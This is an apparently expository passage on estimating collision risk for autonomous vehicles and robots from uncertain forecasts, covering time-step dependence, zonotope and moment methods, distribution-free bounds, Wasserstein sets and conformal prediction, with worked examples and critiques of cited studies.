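The integral of a Gaussian over a disc or an ellipse generally has no simple formula, but fast numerical methods exist. Jasour, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Nonlinear Risk Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Learned Conditional Probabilistic Models*, tested several on 500 traffic scenarios, each with a three-component forecast over 30 steps. One method, which approximates the distribution of the squared distance with a chi-squared distribution, took 27 ms per scenario, and its relative error at the worst step averaged 0.02%. Counting collisions among 100,000 samples took 1.3 seconds and had an error of 12%. Both errors are relative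 to the exact integral of the same forecast, so they do not include error in the forecast itself.

A common shortcut is to multiply the density at the centre of $S$ by the area of $S$, as the pedestrian planner of Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues does. This works if the density hardly changes across $S$. The table shows what happens when it changes more, for a combined radius of 1 m and a Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every direction.

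| Forecast | Exact probability | Density times area |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the machine, σ = 2 m | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| Centred on the machine, σ = 0.5 m | 86.5% | 200% |
| Centred 3 m away, σ = 0.5 m | 0.0017% | 0.000003% |

In the last row, the shortcut underestimates the risk by a factor of about 570, because nearly all of the probability in the disc lies at the edge closest to the agent. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi warn in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) that the shortcut is not guaranteed to give an upper bound. Using the highest density anywhere in the disc guarantees one, but in the last row that bound is 0.067%, about 40 times the exact value.

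### Combining the steps

Suppose a path has 30 steps with a collision probability of 1% at each. If a collision at one step means a collision at all of them, the total risk is 1%. If the steps are independent, it is $1-0.99^{30}$, or 26%. The total can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, which is 30% here. This limit is called the *union bound*, and the total reaches it if no two steps can both have a collision.

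All three totals are compatible with the same 30 single-step forecasts. The dependence between steps is therefore part of the distribution's shape, and a designer who assumes independence fixes that part in advance. With a risk threshold of δ = 5%, the assumption about dependence alone determines whether the planner accepts the path.

The right link depends on what is uncertain and on how the machine moves. Paiola and colleagues describe three cases:

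- Rocks fall at random into part of a mine, so each moment brings a new and nearly independent risk.
- A pillar stands still, but the robot does not know exactly where. The risk is the probability that the pillar is anywhere in the area the robot sweeps.
- A boat crosses a minefield where the mines drift slowly. Only newly covered water adds risk, but the return trip is not automatically safe.

A single source of uncertainty, such as the pillar's position, does not always give the lowest total risk. If the robot stays in one place for 30 steps, with a 1% chance that the pillar is there, the total risk is 1%. If it drives through 30 separate places, each with a 1% chance of containing the pillar, the total risk is 30%.

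Assuming that the risks at each step are independent also makes the result depend on the time step. If the planner divides the same path into 300 steps and each still has a 1% risk, the computed total rises to 95%. Paiola and colleagues point out that it approaches 100% as the steps get finer, whatever the path. Steps that are too far apart can make the computed risk too low. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, two vehicles get 10 m closer in half a second, so in the prediction one can pass through the other between two checks.

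The union bound is safe as long as the steps are close enough together, but it makes the planner use probabilities from further out in the tail, where the assumed distribution is less reliable. To keep the total risk at or below 1% over 30 steps, a planner that divides the risk equally must keep the risk at each step below 0.033%. With a Gaussian and a limit on one side, this raises the margin from 2.3 to 3.4 standard deviations.

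### Risk as a rate over time

*On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots* (2018) explains why a planner cannot simply accumulate the risks of separate moments. Two bodies that touch at one moment may still be touching at the next, so the second moment should count only if no collision has happened before. The exact total is

$$1-\prod_t\big(1-P(\text{collision at }t\mid\text{no earlier collision})\big).$$

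These conditional probabilities depend on the joint distribution over all steps, which is expensive to compute even when it is known.

Another approach calculates how often an agent *enters* the collision region and ignores how long it stays. *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications* (2017) derives an upper bound on this rate and integrates it over time. The result does not grow just because the planner uses finer time steps. However, the entry rate depends on position and velocity together, and a forecast of positions alone does not contain this information.

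*Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* needs only positions. The method first computes the collision probability $P(t)$ at 24 moments by integrating the forecast over the machine's actual rectangle, using a 12 × 12 set of points. It represents the other car by its four corners and its centre. It then converts each probability into a rate and treats collisions as a *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently at a rate that may change:

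$$\lambda(t)=\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)},\qquad P_{\text{path}}=1-\exp\left(-\int_0^T\lambda(t)\,dt\right).$$

Weiss and Behl, who developed the method, tested it on 446 six-second overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulator. For each manoeuvre, they built a distribution of smooth paths around the other car's recorded path, sampled 2,000 of them and calculated the share that led to a collision. Their method's estimate differed from this share by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 45 points for a method that treats the steps as independent. Their method took 1 ms, while the sampling took 55 ms.

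The large gap suggests that independence is a poor assumption for smooth paths, but the shape used to represent the cars probably matters too. Another baseline avoided this assumption by using only the highest risk at any single moment, but it represented the cars as circles, and its error was 48 points. A circle that encloses a 5.2 m by 2.0 m racing car is 5.6 m wide, so two cars driving safely side by side can appear to collide.

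The formula's result also implicitly depends on the unit of time, because the rate $\lambda$ comes from a probability, which has no units, and the integral multiplies it by a time in seconds. For a constant risk of 1% over six seconds, the formula gives 5.9%, almost the same as six independent chances of 1%, one per second. With time in minutes, it would give 0.1%. One second happens to work well for these overtakes, but the engineer would have to check whether another interval fits slower or faster encounters better.

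### Why most forecasts omit the link

Most neural predictors output a separate distribution for each step because this keeps the output small and the loss simple. For 12 two-dimensional positions, separate Gaussians need 36 covariance parameters, while one Gaussian over the whole path needs 300. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, for example, trains with a sum of two-dimensional Gaussian losses, one per step. Jasour and colleagues note that most work on behaviour prediction assumes independence across time, sometimes only conditional on the mode.

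Sharing one mode across all steps corrects the worst error caused by treating the steps as independent. Suppose a 12-step forecast for the cyclist in example A, who passes 2 m to the left or right, gives the two sides equal weight. If the side is sampled separately at each step, only one path in 2,048 stays on the same side throughout. A robot that stands at +2 m for three of these steps has a collision risk of 45.2% at each, and independent sampling would raise the total to 84%. With a shared mode, the total cannot exceed about 50%, because the cyclist has a 50% chance of passing on the other side.

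*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) makes the same distinction between a separate mixture at each step and one mixture of complete paths. Both can have the same distribution at every step, so testing one step at a time cannot distinguish them. Even when the steps share a mode, they remain independent within that mode unless the designer adds a joint covariance.

*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) adds links between time steps to a diffusion predictor. For each mode, a small network outputs the inverse of the covariance matrix for the whole path. One part of this matrix connects neighbouring steps, and another represents patterns across the whole path. In a simulated corridor with three pedestrians, the links lowered the NLL of whole paths from −39.3 to −57.5 before a final rescaling of the spreads. With 12 pedestrians, it fell from −35.2 to −49.7. The extra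 network and the rescaling take less than 1 ms.

These scores are good evidence, at least in simulation, that treating each step separately discards useful information. Xue and colleagues also report more successful navigation, but their planner uses only the position distribution at each step, so that result does not show whether a joint distribution improves the risk calculation.

### Hybrid probabilistic zonotopes

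Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, build part of the link into the output itself. A *zonotope* is a symmetric shape with flat sides, made by adding line segments in different directions. Their network outputs the position at step $t$ as

$$\mathbf{z}_t=\mathbf{c}_t+G_{b,t}\,\boldsymbol\beta+G_{d,t}\,\boldsymbol\alpha+G_{s,t}\,\boldsymbol\nu_t.$$

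Here $\mathbf{c}_t$ is a centre, and the three matrices $G$ set the size and direction of three kinds of uncertainty:

- $\boldsymbol\beta$ contains values of −1 or +1 and selects the mode, such as passing left or right.
- $\boldsymbol\alpha$ contains values between −1 and +1 and represents bounded drift, such as a driver who stays slightly to one side of the lane.
- $\boldsymbol\nu_t$ is Gaussian noise.

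The software draws $\boldsymbol\beta$ and $\boldsymbol\alpha$ once for the whole path and a new $\boldsymbol\nu_t$ at each step. A car that drifts left early in a sampled path therefore tends to stay left.

Within a mode, the error $r$ in one coordinate is the sum of a uniform drift between $-a$ and $a$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its density has an explicit formula:

$$f(r)=\frac{\Phi\big((a+r)/\sigma\big)+\Phi\big((a-r)/\sigma\big)-1}{2a}.$$

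If $a$ is much larger than $\sigma$, this density has a flat top and steep sides. Zhang and Alanwar prove that no finite Gaussian mixture can reproduce it exactly. They also show that training has to use this formula, because with a Gaussian of the same variance, the loss depends only on the total spread and the network cannot separate drift from noise.

The shared drift lets the model refine its forecast of later positions as the agent moves. Once the first eight of 12 pedestrian positions were known, the forecast's standard deviation fell by 24% and its error at the final position fell by 17%. For a Gaussian mixture with the same encoder, the standard deviation fell by only 4%, and the error rose by 10%.

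The output still fixes much of the distribution's shape. Its tails fall off as fast as a Gaussian's, and in the main version all modes have equal weight. The car in example B cuts in 1% of the time, but an output with two modes would either put the chance at 50% or have no separate mode for cutting in. A version with learned weights was about equally accurate. The shared drift is an assumption the designers add when they draw paths. It is not tested against the data, because the training loss multiplies the densities of the coordinates as if each had its own drift.

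### The collision test on nuScenes

Zhang and Alanwar compared this output with a two-component Gaussian mixture on 39,829 recorded vehicle paths from the nuScenes driving data. Each forecast covered six seconds in 12 steps. For each path, they placed an imaginary stationary obstacle near the vehicle's true future positions, offset randomly with a standard deviation of 2.5 m in each direction. They counted a collision if the recorded vehicle came within 2 m of the obstacle at any of nine steps, which happened in about a third of cases.

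Each predictor generated 500 whole paths, and the simulated planner braked if the share of them that hit the obstacle exceeded a threshold. The researchers tried 20 thresholds and, for each predictor, reported the one that brought the false alarm rate closest to 10%. A collision counted against the predictor if the planner had not braked.

| Test | Hybrid zonotope | Two-component mixture |
|---|---|---|
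| Any of nine steps, collisions | 6.73% | 9.70% |
| Single step, collisions | 8.01% | 6.32% |

The hybrid zonotope had about 30% fewer collisions than the mixture over the whole path, and slightly fewer false alarms (9.5% compared with 10.6%). The mixture did better on single steps. The results varied little across three training runs, so the differences are probably not due to chance in training.

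Zhang and Alanwar attribute the reversal to correlation between steps. They argue that the shared mode and drift make collisions at neighbouring steps strongly positively correlated, and that the mixture underestimates the joint risk because its noise is independent at each step. By the arithmetic above, however, positive correlation lowers the probability of at least one collision. If the risk is 1% at each of nine steps, the total is 8.6% when collisions are independent and 1% when they always occur together. Independent noise would lower the probability of a collision at all the steps, but the test did not measure that.

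A shared drift can raise the total collision risk if a collision at one step rules out a collision at another, as with the robot that drives through 30 separate places. A fast car passing a small obstacle can come close to this. In these cases, collisions at different steps are negatively correlated, whereas the proposed explanation relies on positive correlation.

An overall bias in the computed risk also cannot explain the result, because each predictor had its own threshold. The result depends on whether each predictor ranks dangerous scenes above safe ones, and assuming that noise is independent between time steps could distort that ranking. Suppose a slow car stays near the obstacle for nine steps, with a 5% collision risk at each, and a fast car is near it for only one such step. With independent noise, the total risk is 37% for the slow car and 5% for the fast car. But if the slow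 driver's deviation from the predicted path hardly changes between steps, the true risk may be close to 5% for both.

A second test fits this account better. In 5,000 scenarios, the planner reconsidered its decision at four successive moments, using the same 10% threshold for both predictors. The predictors missed about the same share of collisions (32.5% for the hybrid zonotope and 33.3% for the mixture), but the mixture had twice as many false alarms (13.0% compared with 6.5%). With the mixture, the planner also changed its decision more than twice as often. Independent noise would produce too many alarms, but different spreads at the individual steps could also cause them.

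An engineer could tell these explanations apart by drawing a new drift for every step of the hybrid zonotope and leaving everything else unchanged. The single-step distributions would stay the same, so any change in the collision rate would come from the link between steps.

The result also does not carry over well to other data. When Zhang and Alanwar applied the trained networks to the nuPlan dataset, the hybrid zonotope ranked a dangerous case above a safe one only 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a subset with vehicles close by, it did so 54.7% of the time, compared with 38.8% for the mixture. The main test also used an imaginary obstacle placed with knowledge of the true future, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how many real crashes the method would prevent.

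### Risk from moments

Some predictors forecast a driver's acceleration and steering instead of positions, so the resulting positions have a curved spread. Jasour and colleagues avoid assuming a shape for this spread by calculating its *moments*, the averages of quantities such as $x$, $x^2$ and $xy$.

The car's state consists of its two position coordinates, $v\cos\theta$, $v\sin\theta$, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $v$ is speed and $\theta$ is heading. Written this way, the nonlinear motion becomes a matrix multiplication at each step. The moments of these six quantities at the next step can then be computed exactly from their current moments and the moments of the predicted controls.

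Moments do not determine the collision probability, but they limit it. Let $g$ be a quantity that is positive when the machine is safe and zero or negative in a collision. If its average is positive, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$P(g\le0)\le\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g)+E[g]^2}.$$

This bound holds for every distribution with that mean and variance, and planners can also use such bounds as constraints. If the mean of $g$ is three standard deviations above zero, the bound is 10%, whereas the probability under a Gaussian is 0.13%.

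In 50 scenarios from the driving simulator CARLA, this method took 80 ms on average to assess a path, while sampling a million times took 140 seconds. At the worst step of each path, the bound was on average 1.2 percentage points above the sampled risk. That may be acceptable for a threshold of 5%, but this excess alone is larger than a threshold of 1%. *Sum-of-squares* optimisation uses higher moments to find a tighter bound, especially in the tails. It took 42 to 49 ms per step, or more than a second for 30 steps, which Jasour and colleagues consider too slow for use while driving.

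The paper's bound on collision risk at a single step does not depend on the distribution's shape, but its formula for the whole path assumes that the steps are independent. That assumption conflicts with the paper's motion model, in which each position is the previous one plus a short movement. Adding the bounds for the separate steps would avoid the assumption but give a more cautious result. Neither version corrects errors in the moments the network predicts.

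### Risk from whole sampled paths

If a predictor generates complete paths, the planner doesn't need to combine risks from separate steps. MMD-OPT, the method of Sharma and Singh, records the vehicles' deepest overlap on each sampled path, or zero if they never overlap. A path with collisions at several steps therefore counts only once, and the calculation keeps the correlations between steps that are present in the samples.

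Counting the paths with an overlap would estimate the collision probability, but the count is crude with only a few samples. Sharma and Singh instead measure how far the recorded overlaps are from a distribution in which every overlap is zero. Their measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), compares two sets of values with a *kernel*, a function that is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as they move apart. When one value is always zero, the squared discrepancy is

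$$E[k(f,f')]-2E[k(f,0)]+1,$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are independent draws of the overlap and $k$ is the kernel. Suppose one of five equally weighted paths has a collision. If the overlap is so deep that its kernel value with zero is almost 0, the measure is 0.08. For a slight overlap with a kernel value of 0.9, it is 0.008. Simple counting gives 20% in both cases. The planner can therefore see that a small change of path has made a collision less severe, but the measure is not a probability, so the designer cannot compare it with δ.

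The other part of the method chooses which samples to use. It draws 100 paths for each obstacle, then searches for the small weighted subset that most closely resembles the full set by the same kind of measure. The planner checks for collisions only along the paths in this subset.

MMD-OPT selected its five samples per obstacle from 100, while the methods it was compared with drew only five. This helps explain its lower collision rates, especially when the obstacle's position had two modes. The comparison is fair if collision checks take a lot of computation and sampling takes little, as Sharma and Singh assume. If a diffusion model needs many passes to generate each path, drawing 100 may take more computation than checking them.

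Selecting paths from a larger set can lose rare manoeuvres. In example B, the 100 samples contain one cut-in on average, and the search may leave it out because a single path in 100 hardly affects how closely the selection resembles the full set. The links between time steps are also only as accurate as the generator makes them. If it adds independent noise at every step, counting whole paths gives the same error as multiplying the separate probabilities.

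## Adding safety margins that do not depend on the shape

Most of the risk calculations so far assume the predicted distribution is correct, so an error in its shape carries over into the computed risk. A designer can instead add a margin that holds for many shapes. The margin can be based on the forecast's mean and variance, the worst distribution in a specified set, or the predictor's past errors. Each approach makes its own assumptions and needs either a very wide margin or a great deal of data when δ is small.

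### Bounds from the mean and variance

Let $g$ again be a quantity that is positive when the machine is safe, such as the gap to another car, with a mean $k$ standard deviations above zero. The one-sided Chebyshev bound that Jasour and colleagues use, also called *Cantelli's inequality*, limits the probability that $g \le 0$ to at most $1/(1+k^2)$. For $k=3$ this is 10%, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian. No smaller bound would be valid for all shapes, because a gap that is zero 10% of the time and 3.33 standard deviations the rest of the time has a mean of exactly three standard deviations.

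Wang and colleagues point out that Cantelli's inequality is often exact only for discrete distributions with two values. Real gaps seldom take only two values, and the paper uses tighter bounds where more is known about $g$. If the distribution of $g$ has a single peak and $k$ is at least 1.3, the *Vysochanskij-Petunin inequality* multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9, which gives 4.4% for $k=3$. If it is also symmetric, the *Gauss inequality* gives $2/(9k^2)$, or 2.5%. The table shows the margin that each inequality requires, in standard deviations.

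| Risk threshold δ | Gaussian | One peak, symmetric | One peak | Any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 14.9 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 5.6 | 4,700 | 6,700 | 10,000 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the last entry corresponds to a margin of 5 km, so these bounds are usable when δ is a few per cent but not when it is 10⁻⁸.

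The choice of inequality matters for the car that rarely cuts in (example B). A shift of 3 m is 6.45 standard deviations from the mean. Cantelli's inequality limits the risk to 2.3%, which is above the true 0.95%. The fitted Gaussian gives only 6 in 100 billion. The Gauss inequality gives 0.53%, which is too low because this distribution has two peaks and is not symmetric.

### Why bounding each component is tighter

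If a planner computes one mean and variance for a whole mixture forecast, the distance between the modes increases the variance and can make the bound on collision probability needlessly high. Suppose another car is equally likely to pass with a gap of 2 m or turn off and leave a gap of 10 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The gap has an overall mean of 6 m and a standard deviation of 4 m, so $k$ is only 1.5 and Cantelli's bound is 31%. Bounding the two cases separately gives 0.99% for the pass and 0.04% for the turn, and their weighted average is 0.5%.

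Wang and colleagues prove that the weighted sum of the component bounds is never larger than the bound for the whole mixture, if the inequality applies to every component. The sum is almost always smaller. Bounding each component separately also lets the planner use an inequality that requires a single peak, even though the mixture has several. However, the sum depends on the predicted weights, so if the network gives a dangerous mode half its real probability, that mode's contribution to the bound is also half what it should be.

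The planner covers the other vehicle with circles and surrounds its own vehicle with an ellipse. It limits the probability that the centre of any circle enters the ellipse. It plans five seconds ahead in 50 steps and solved 2,000 planning problems in an average of 12.9 ms each, which is fast enough for use while driving.

The bounds therefore take little computation, but they can require a lot of space. One of Wang and colleagues' plans used the single-peak inequality with a limit of 0.0005 per step, which adds up to at most 2.5% over the 50 steps. That limit requires $k$ to be about 30. Here $g$ is a squared distance, and at long range its standard deviation is roughly twice the distance times the standard deviation of the position. The other vehicle's centre therefore has to stay about 60 position standard deviations away, before allowing for the size of the vehicles. That is 6 m if the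 standard deviation is 10 cm and 30 m if it is 50 cm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results can be excessively conservative because the bounds are so general.

### The moments must be right

A Gaussian network trained under ideal conditions outputs the correct mean and covariance even when the true distribution has a different shape. Cantelli's inequality requires nothing more if $g$ is a distance along a straight line. If $g$ is a squared distance, its variance depends on averages of powers of the position up to the fourth, which the Gaussian can get wrong. In the earlier mix of easy and difficult scenes, the true average fourth power of the deviation is 6.5 times what the fitted Gaussian implies. A planner that takes this average from the Gaussian again relies on the assumed shape, which the bound was meant to avoid.

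Estimation errors also reduce the safety margin. In a simple example from *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021), a planner adds the correct number of standard deviations to a mean estimated from samples. The estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so the real risk exceeds the allowed risk δ half the time, however many samples the planner has. The excess is usually small. With 100 samples and a Gaussian, a typical error in the mean raises a 1% risk to about 1.3%. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour remove the excess by adding a margin for errors in the mean and covariance, but their formulas for it assume Gaussian data.

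### Planning against the worst distribution in a set

*Distributionally robust planning* states the same idea more generally. The designer specifies a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions that might be true, called the *ambiguity set*, and requires

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}P(\text{collision})\le\delta.$$

If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance, and the machine must stay on one side of a straight line, the worst-case probability of crossing the line equals Cantelli's bound. Such a *moment set* can also allow for errors in the mean and covariance, as Delage and Ye proposed in 2010. *Collaborative-Online-Learning-Enabled Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) extends their set to obstacles with several modes by building one moment set per mode and combining them. The method also allows for uncertainty in the modes' probabilities.

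*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) criticizes an earlier planner of this kind for assuming that the mean and covariance are known and for dividing the risk equally among all obstacles, near or far. With 20 obstacles and δ = 1%, each obstacle gets 0.05%, and the Cantelli margin rises from 9.9 to 44.7 standard deviations. Most of the risk allowance goes to obstacles the machine could never reach.

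A *Wasserstein set* is built from samples. It contains every distribution within a chosen earth mover's distance (probability moved times distance moved) of the sampled one. The planner then calculates the highest collision probability under any distribution in the set.

*Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) computes the worst-case risk by sorting the samples by their distance from the collision zone and moving the nearest ones into it first. For example, suppose there are 100 samples, each with a probability of 1%, and the radius is 1 cm. None is in the collision zone, but two are 0.5 m and 0.6 m away, and the others are further off. Moving the nearest sample into the zone uses $0.01\times0.5=0.005$ m, half the radius. The other half is enough to move 83% of the next sample's probability. The worst-case risk is therefore 1.83%, although counting the samples in the zone gives zero.

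A larger radius makes the planner more cautious. If all the samples are the same distance from the collision zone, the worst-case risk is the radius divided by that distance. With a radius of 1 cm, a δ of 1% requires a distance of 1 m, a δ of 0.1% requires 10 m, and a δ of 10⁻⁸ requires 1,000 km.

The designer should choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. *Learn-To-Propagate* derives the radius from independent samples, without requiring a known bound on the outcomes. More samples allow a smaller radius, but it shrinks slowly when the distribution has many dimensions. For one position on the ground, halving the typical distance between the sampled and true distributions takes about four times as many samples. For a path of 12 positions, which has 24 coordinates, it can take 17 million times as many.

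If a neural network generates the samples, the radius must also cover the difference between the network's distribution and real behaviour. The generated samples contain no information about that difference.

Many planners with Wasserstein sets limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average severity over the worst share δ of outcomes, because it is easier to optimise than the collision probability. Keeping this average at a safe level keeps the collision probability at or below δ, but it can reject paths that already meet that limit. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* instead computes the exact worst-case collision probability without an optimiser. The obstacles can have any shape, and the amount of computation does not grow with their number.

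*U-OBCA* (2026) applies Wasserstein sets to a vehicle in a narrow space, among round and polygonal obstacles whose positions and headings are uncertain. Polygons help here because a circle enclosing a car is much wider than the car. The method assumes that the obstacles' shapes and sizes are known exactly and that errors in position and heading are independent. The second assumption is doubtful for forecasts of moving cars, because a car that turns more sharply than predicted ends up with a different heading and further to one side. A planner can therefore be robust to the shape of each error's distribution and still depend on a doubtful assumption that the errors are independent.

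### Conformal prediction with 199 errors

*Conformal prediction* sizes a region from the errors that the predictor made on data outside its training set. For a region with 95% coverage, the *split* version works as follows:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data and set aside 199 other scenes for calibration.
2. In each of these scenes, measure the distance between the predicted and true positions.
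3. Sort the 199 distances and take the 190th smallest.
4. Draw a circle with this radius around every new forecast.

If the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 190th smallest old error is therefore at least 190/200, or 95%. This argument requires only that the scenes are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. It works for any distribution and any predictor, although a poor predictor gets a large circle.

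For $n$ calibration scenes, the designer takes the error with rank

$$p=\lceil(n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 scenes and δ = 0.5%, this is the 199th, the largest error in the set. With any smaller δ, the rank exceeds 199 and the region has to be infinite. A finite region at δ = 10⁻⁸ needs 99,999,999 calibration scenes, and with exactly that many its edge depends on a single recording. This is the same 1/δ growth that Cheng and colleagues found for learned regions.

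Example B provides a direct comparison of the margins, given as the sideways shift that each method allows for. The conformal margin approaches the true requirement as the calibration set grows.

| Risk threshold δ | Fitted Gaussian | Cantelli | True requirement | Fewest scenes for a finite conformal margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 m | 2.0 m | 0.5 m | 19 |
| 0.5% | 1.2 m | 6.5 m | 3.5 m | 199 |
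| 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 m | 4.6 km | 4.9 m | 99,999,999 |

When δ is 5%, the conformal margin leaves no room for the cut-in, but it is still valid because the car cuts in only 1% of the time. Once δ falls below 1% and the calibration set contains enough cut-ins, the conformal margin jumps to several metres, while the Gaussian margin never does.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a known result that gives the distribution of coverage across these sets. With 199 calibration scenes, the coverage has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so a designer with an unlucky set may get only 92%.

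### Planning with conformal regions

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) put conformal prediction regions into a model predictive controller. They calculated a radius for each number of steps ahead from the prediction errors at that step. The planner keeps the machine at least the safety distance plus the corresponding radius from every predicted position. To cover all $T$ steps together, they used the union bound and calibrated each step to a failure probability of δ/$T$.

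The first test used simulated pedestrians, with 2,000 calibration paths, 20 steps of an eighth of a second and δ = 5%. Splitting δ evenly across the steps allows a 0.25% chance of failure at each, so the radius at each step is the fifth-largest of the 2,000 errors. The pedestrians stayed inside the predicted regions at every step in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%. The target was 95%, so the regions were larger than necessary, partly because a pedestrian who is far from the forecast at one step is usually far from it at the next, and the union bound counts both.

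The second test put a car among four pedestrians at a junction in the CARLA simulator. The car violated its safety distance in one of 100 runs, so the violation rate is below 4.7% with 95% confidence, just within the promised limit of 5%. The test departed from the theory in three ways. Lindemann and colleagues had only 1,500 calibration paths, so they divided δ by 30 steps although each run had 60. They used the smallest radius found for each look-ahead time, and they allowed the optimiser to violate the safety distance, at a penalty, when it found no other solution. The result is encouraging but does not strictly test the guarantee, which also requires the planner to find a permitted path at every step.

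Later methods avoid splitting δ among the time steps. They give each calibration path a single score by dividing the error at each step by the typical error for that step and taking the largest result. The 95% radius for this score covers the whole path. A finite radius requires at least 19 calibration paths, compared with 399 for splitting 5% among 20 steps.

### One region for two modes

A circle around a single forecast covers more space than necessary when the agent has two options. For the cyclist in example A, a 95% region centred on the average path extends 2.5 m to each side and includes the safe place behind the obstacle, as the 95% quantile interval does.

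If the predictor outputs both paths, the designer can fix this by measuring the error as the distance from the true position to the nearer path. The 95% radius is then 0.59 m, and the region consists of two strips, each 1.2 m wide, with a free gap of 2.8 m between them. The total width falls from 5 m to 2.4 m with the same coverage. This calculation does not use the predicted probabilities of the two paths, so it works even with networks whose confidence scores are unreliable.

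A union of regions can still omit a rare manoeuvre. If a network never predicts the cut-in in example B, its regions reach 95% coverage while covering only the car's own lane. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* that accurate modes can offset large errors in rare ones in this way.

One approach calibrates the predictions for each manoeuvre separately. A diffusion model generates possible paths, a classifier sorts them by manoeuvre, and conformal prediction then gives an interval for each manoeuvre. The intervals cover a safety score instead of positions. The score is positive if the car meets a safety rule and negative if it breaks the rule. At a junction where turning is safe and driving straight on is not, a single interval for both manoeuvres would run from negative to positive and give little information, whereas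 separate intervals show which manoeuvre is dangerous.

The same approach works for positions, but every mode needs its own calibration data. If 1% of cars cut in, an engineer needs about 20,000 scenes to get 199 recorded cut-ins. If the planner avoids the 95% regions of all the modes, the total risk is at most 5%, however likely each mode is. If it ignores one mode, it has to add that mode's probability to the risk, and conformal prediction for positions does not provide that probability.

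### What the coverage averages over

Conformal coverage is an average over all scenes, so it can be 95% overall but much lower near crossings. A pooled test can miss the same problem. Calibrating separately on scenes near crossings solves this if the engineer has thought of that group and has enough data for it.

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, state the same limit for errors in a robot's model of its own motion. Their guarantee holds on average over planning problems, not for each task.

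A planner can also undermine the guarantee by choosing among many candidate paths. In *JEPA-Shield*, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) use conformal regions around the predicted motion of a parking vehicle, but note that the coverage does not hold simultaneously for all the candidates the planner examines. Suppose the model's error exceeds the region for 5% of candidates, and those errors make the candidates look shorter or safer than they are. A planner that compares hundreds of candidates will tend to pick from that 5%. Natraj and colleagues address this by scoring each calibration problem with the worst error over all the plans the robot might choose. Computing that maximum exactly is usually impossible, so they use a limited set of plans, which makes the guarantee approximate.

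This problem is less serious for forecasts of other agents, because the same region around a pedestrian applies to every path the machine considers. The problem returns if the pedestrian's movements depend on which path the machine takes.

### When conditions change

A region calibrated in light traffic may be too small in heavy traffic. Rahaman and colleagues allow for such shifts by combining conformal prediction with an ambiguity set, which contains every error distribution within a distance $r$ of the calibration errors. They require the stated coverage for every distribution in the set. They measure the distance with a stricter version of the Wasserstein distance, which limits how far any part of the distribution may move, so the correction for a single error is to add $r$ to the radius.

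Estimating $r$ requires data from the new conditions. Rahaman and colleagues use a few recordings of those conditions, or recordings from the most similar conditions they have seen. To keep $r$ small, they first observe how fast the surrounding agents move sideways, then have a diffusion model generate calibration errors that match that motion. Without relevant data, the designer has to guess $r$.

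The experiments used a robot in a simulated corridor with two other agents, in ten settings with altered speeds and destinations. When the robot followed its first plan without replanning, regions based on the original conditions led to frequent safety violations. With generated errors and the correction, coverage stayed at the 90% target and nearly every run was safe.

Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate for a robot that replans is weak evidence that its regions are right. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors also raised the computation time per step from about 42 ms for planning alone to as much as half a second.

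Another approach adjusts the radius during use. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta(e_t-\delta),$$

where $q_t$ is the current radius, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the region and 0 if it fell inside. With δ = 10%, each miss increases the radius nine times as much as each hit reduces it, so the radius settles where one outcome in ten is a miss. Huang, He and Miao, in *CUQDS*, use a version of this rule with existing vehicle predictors on the Argoverse data.

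Rahaman and colleagues object that such a rule guarantees only an average over time. The misses may all come in the first minutes after a car leaves the motorway for a town. The rule also adjusts only after a miss, and the outcome of a five-second forecast is not known for five seconds. It is a sensible way to follow slow changes, but it does not protect against the first miss after a sudden change.

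### When people react to the machine

Lindemann and colleagues assume that the machine's actions do not change how pedestrians move. But a larger region makes a car keep further away, and pedestrians respond to the extra space, which changes the prediction errors. The calibration data then describe how people reacted when the car drove closer to them.

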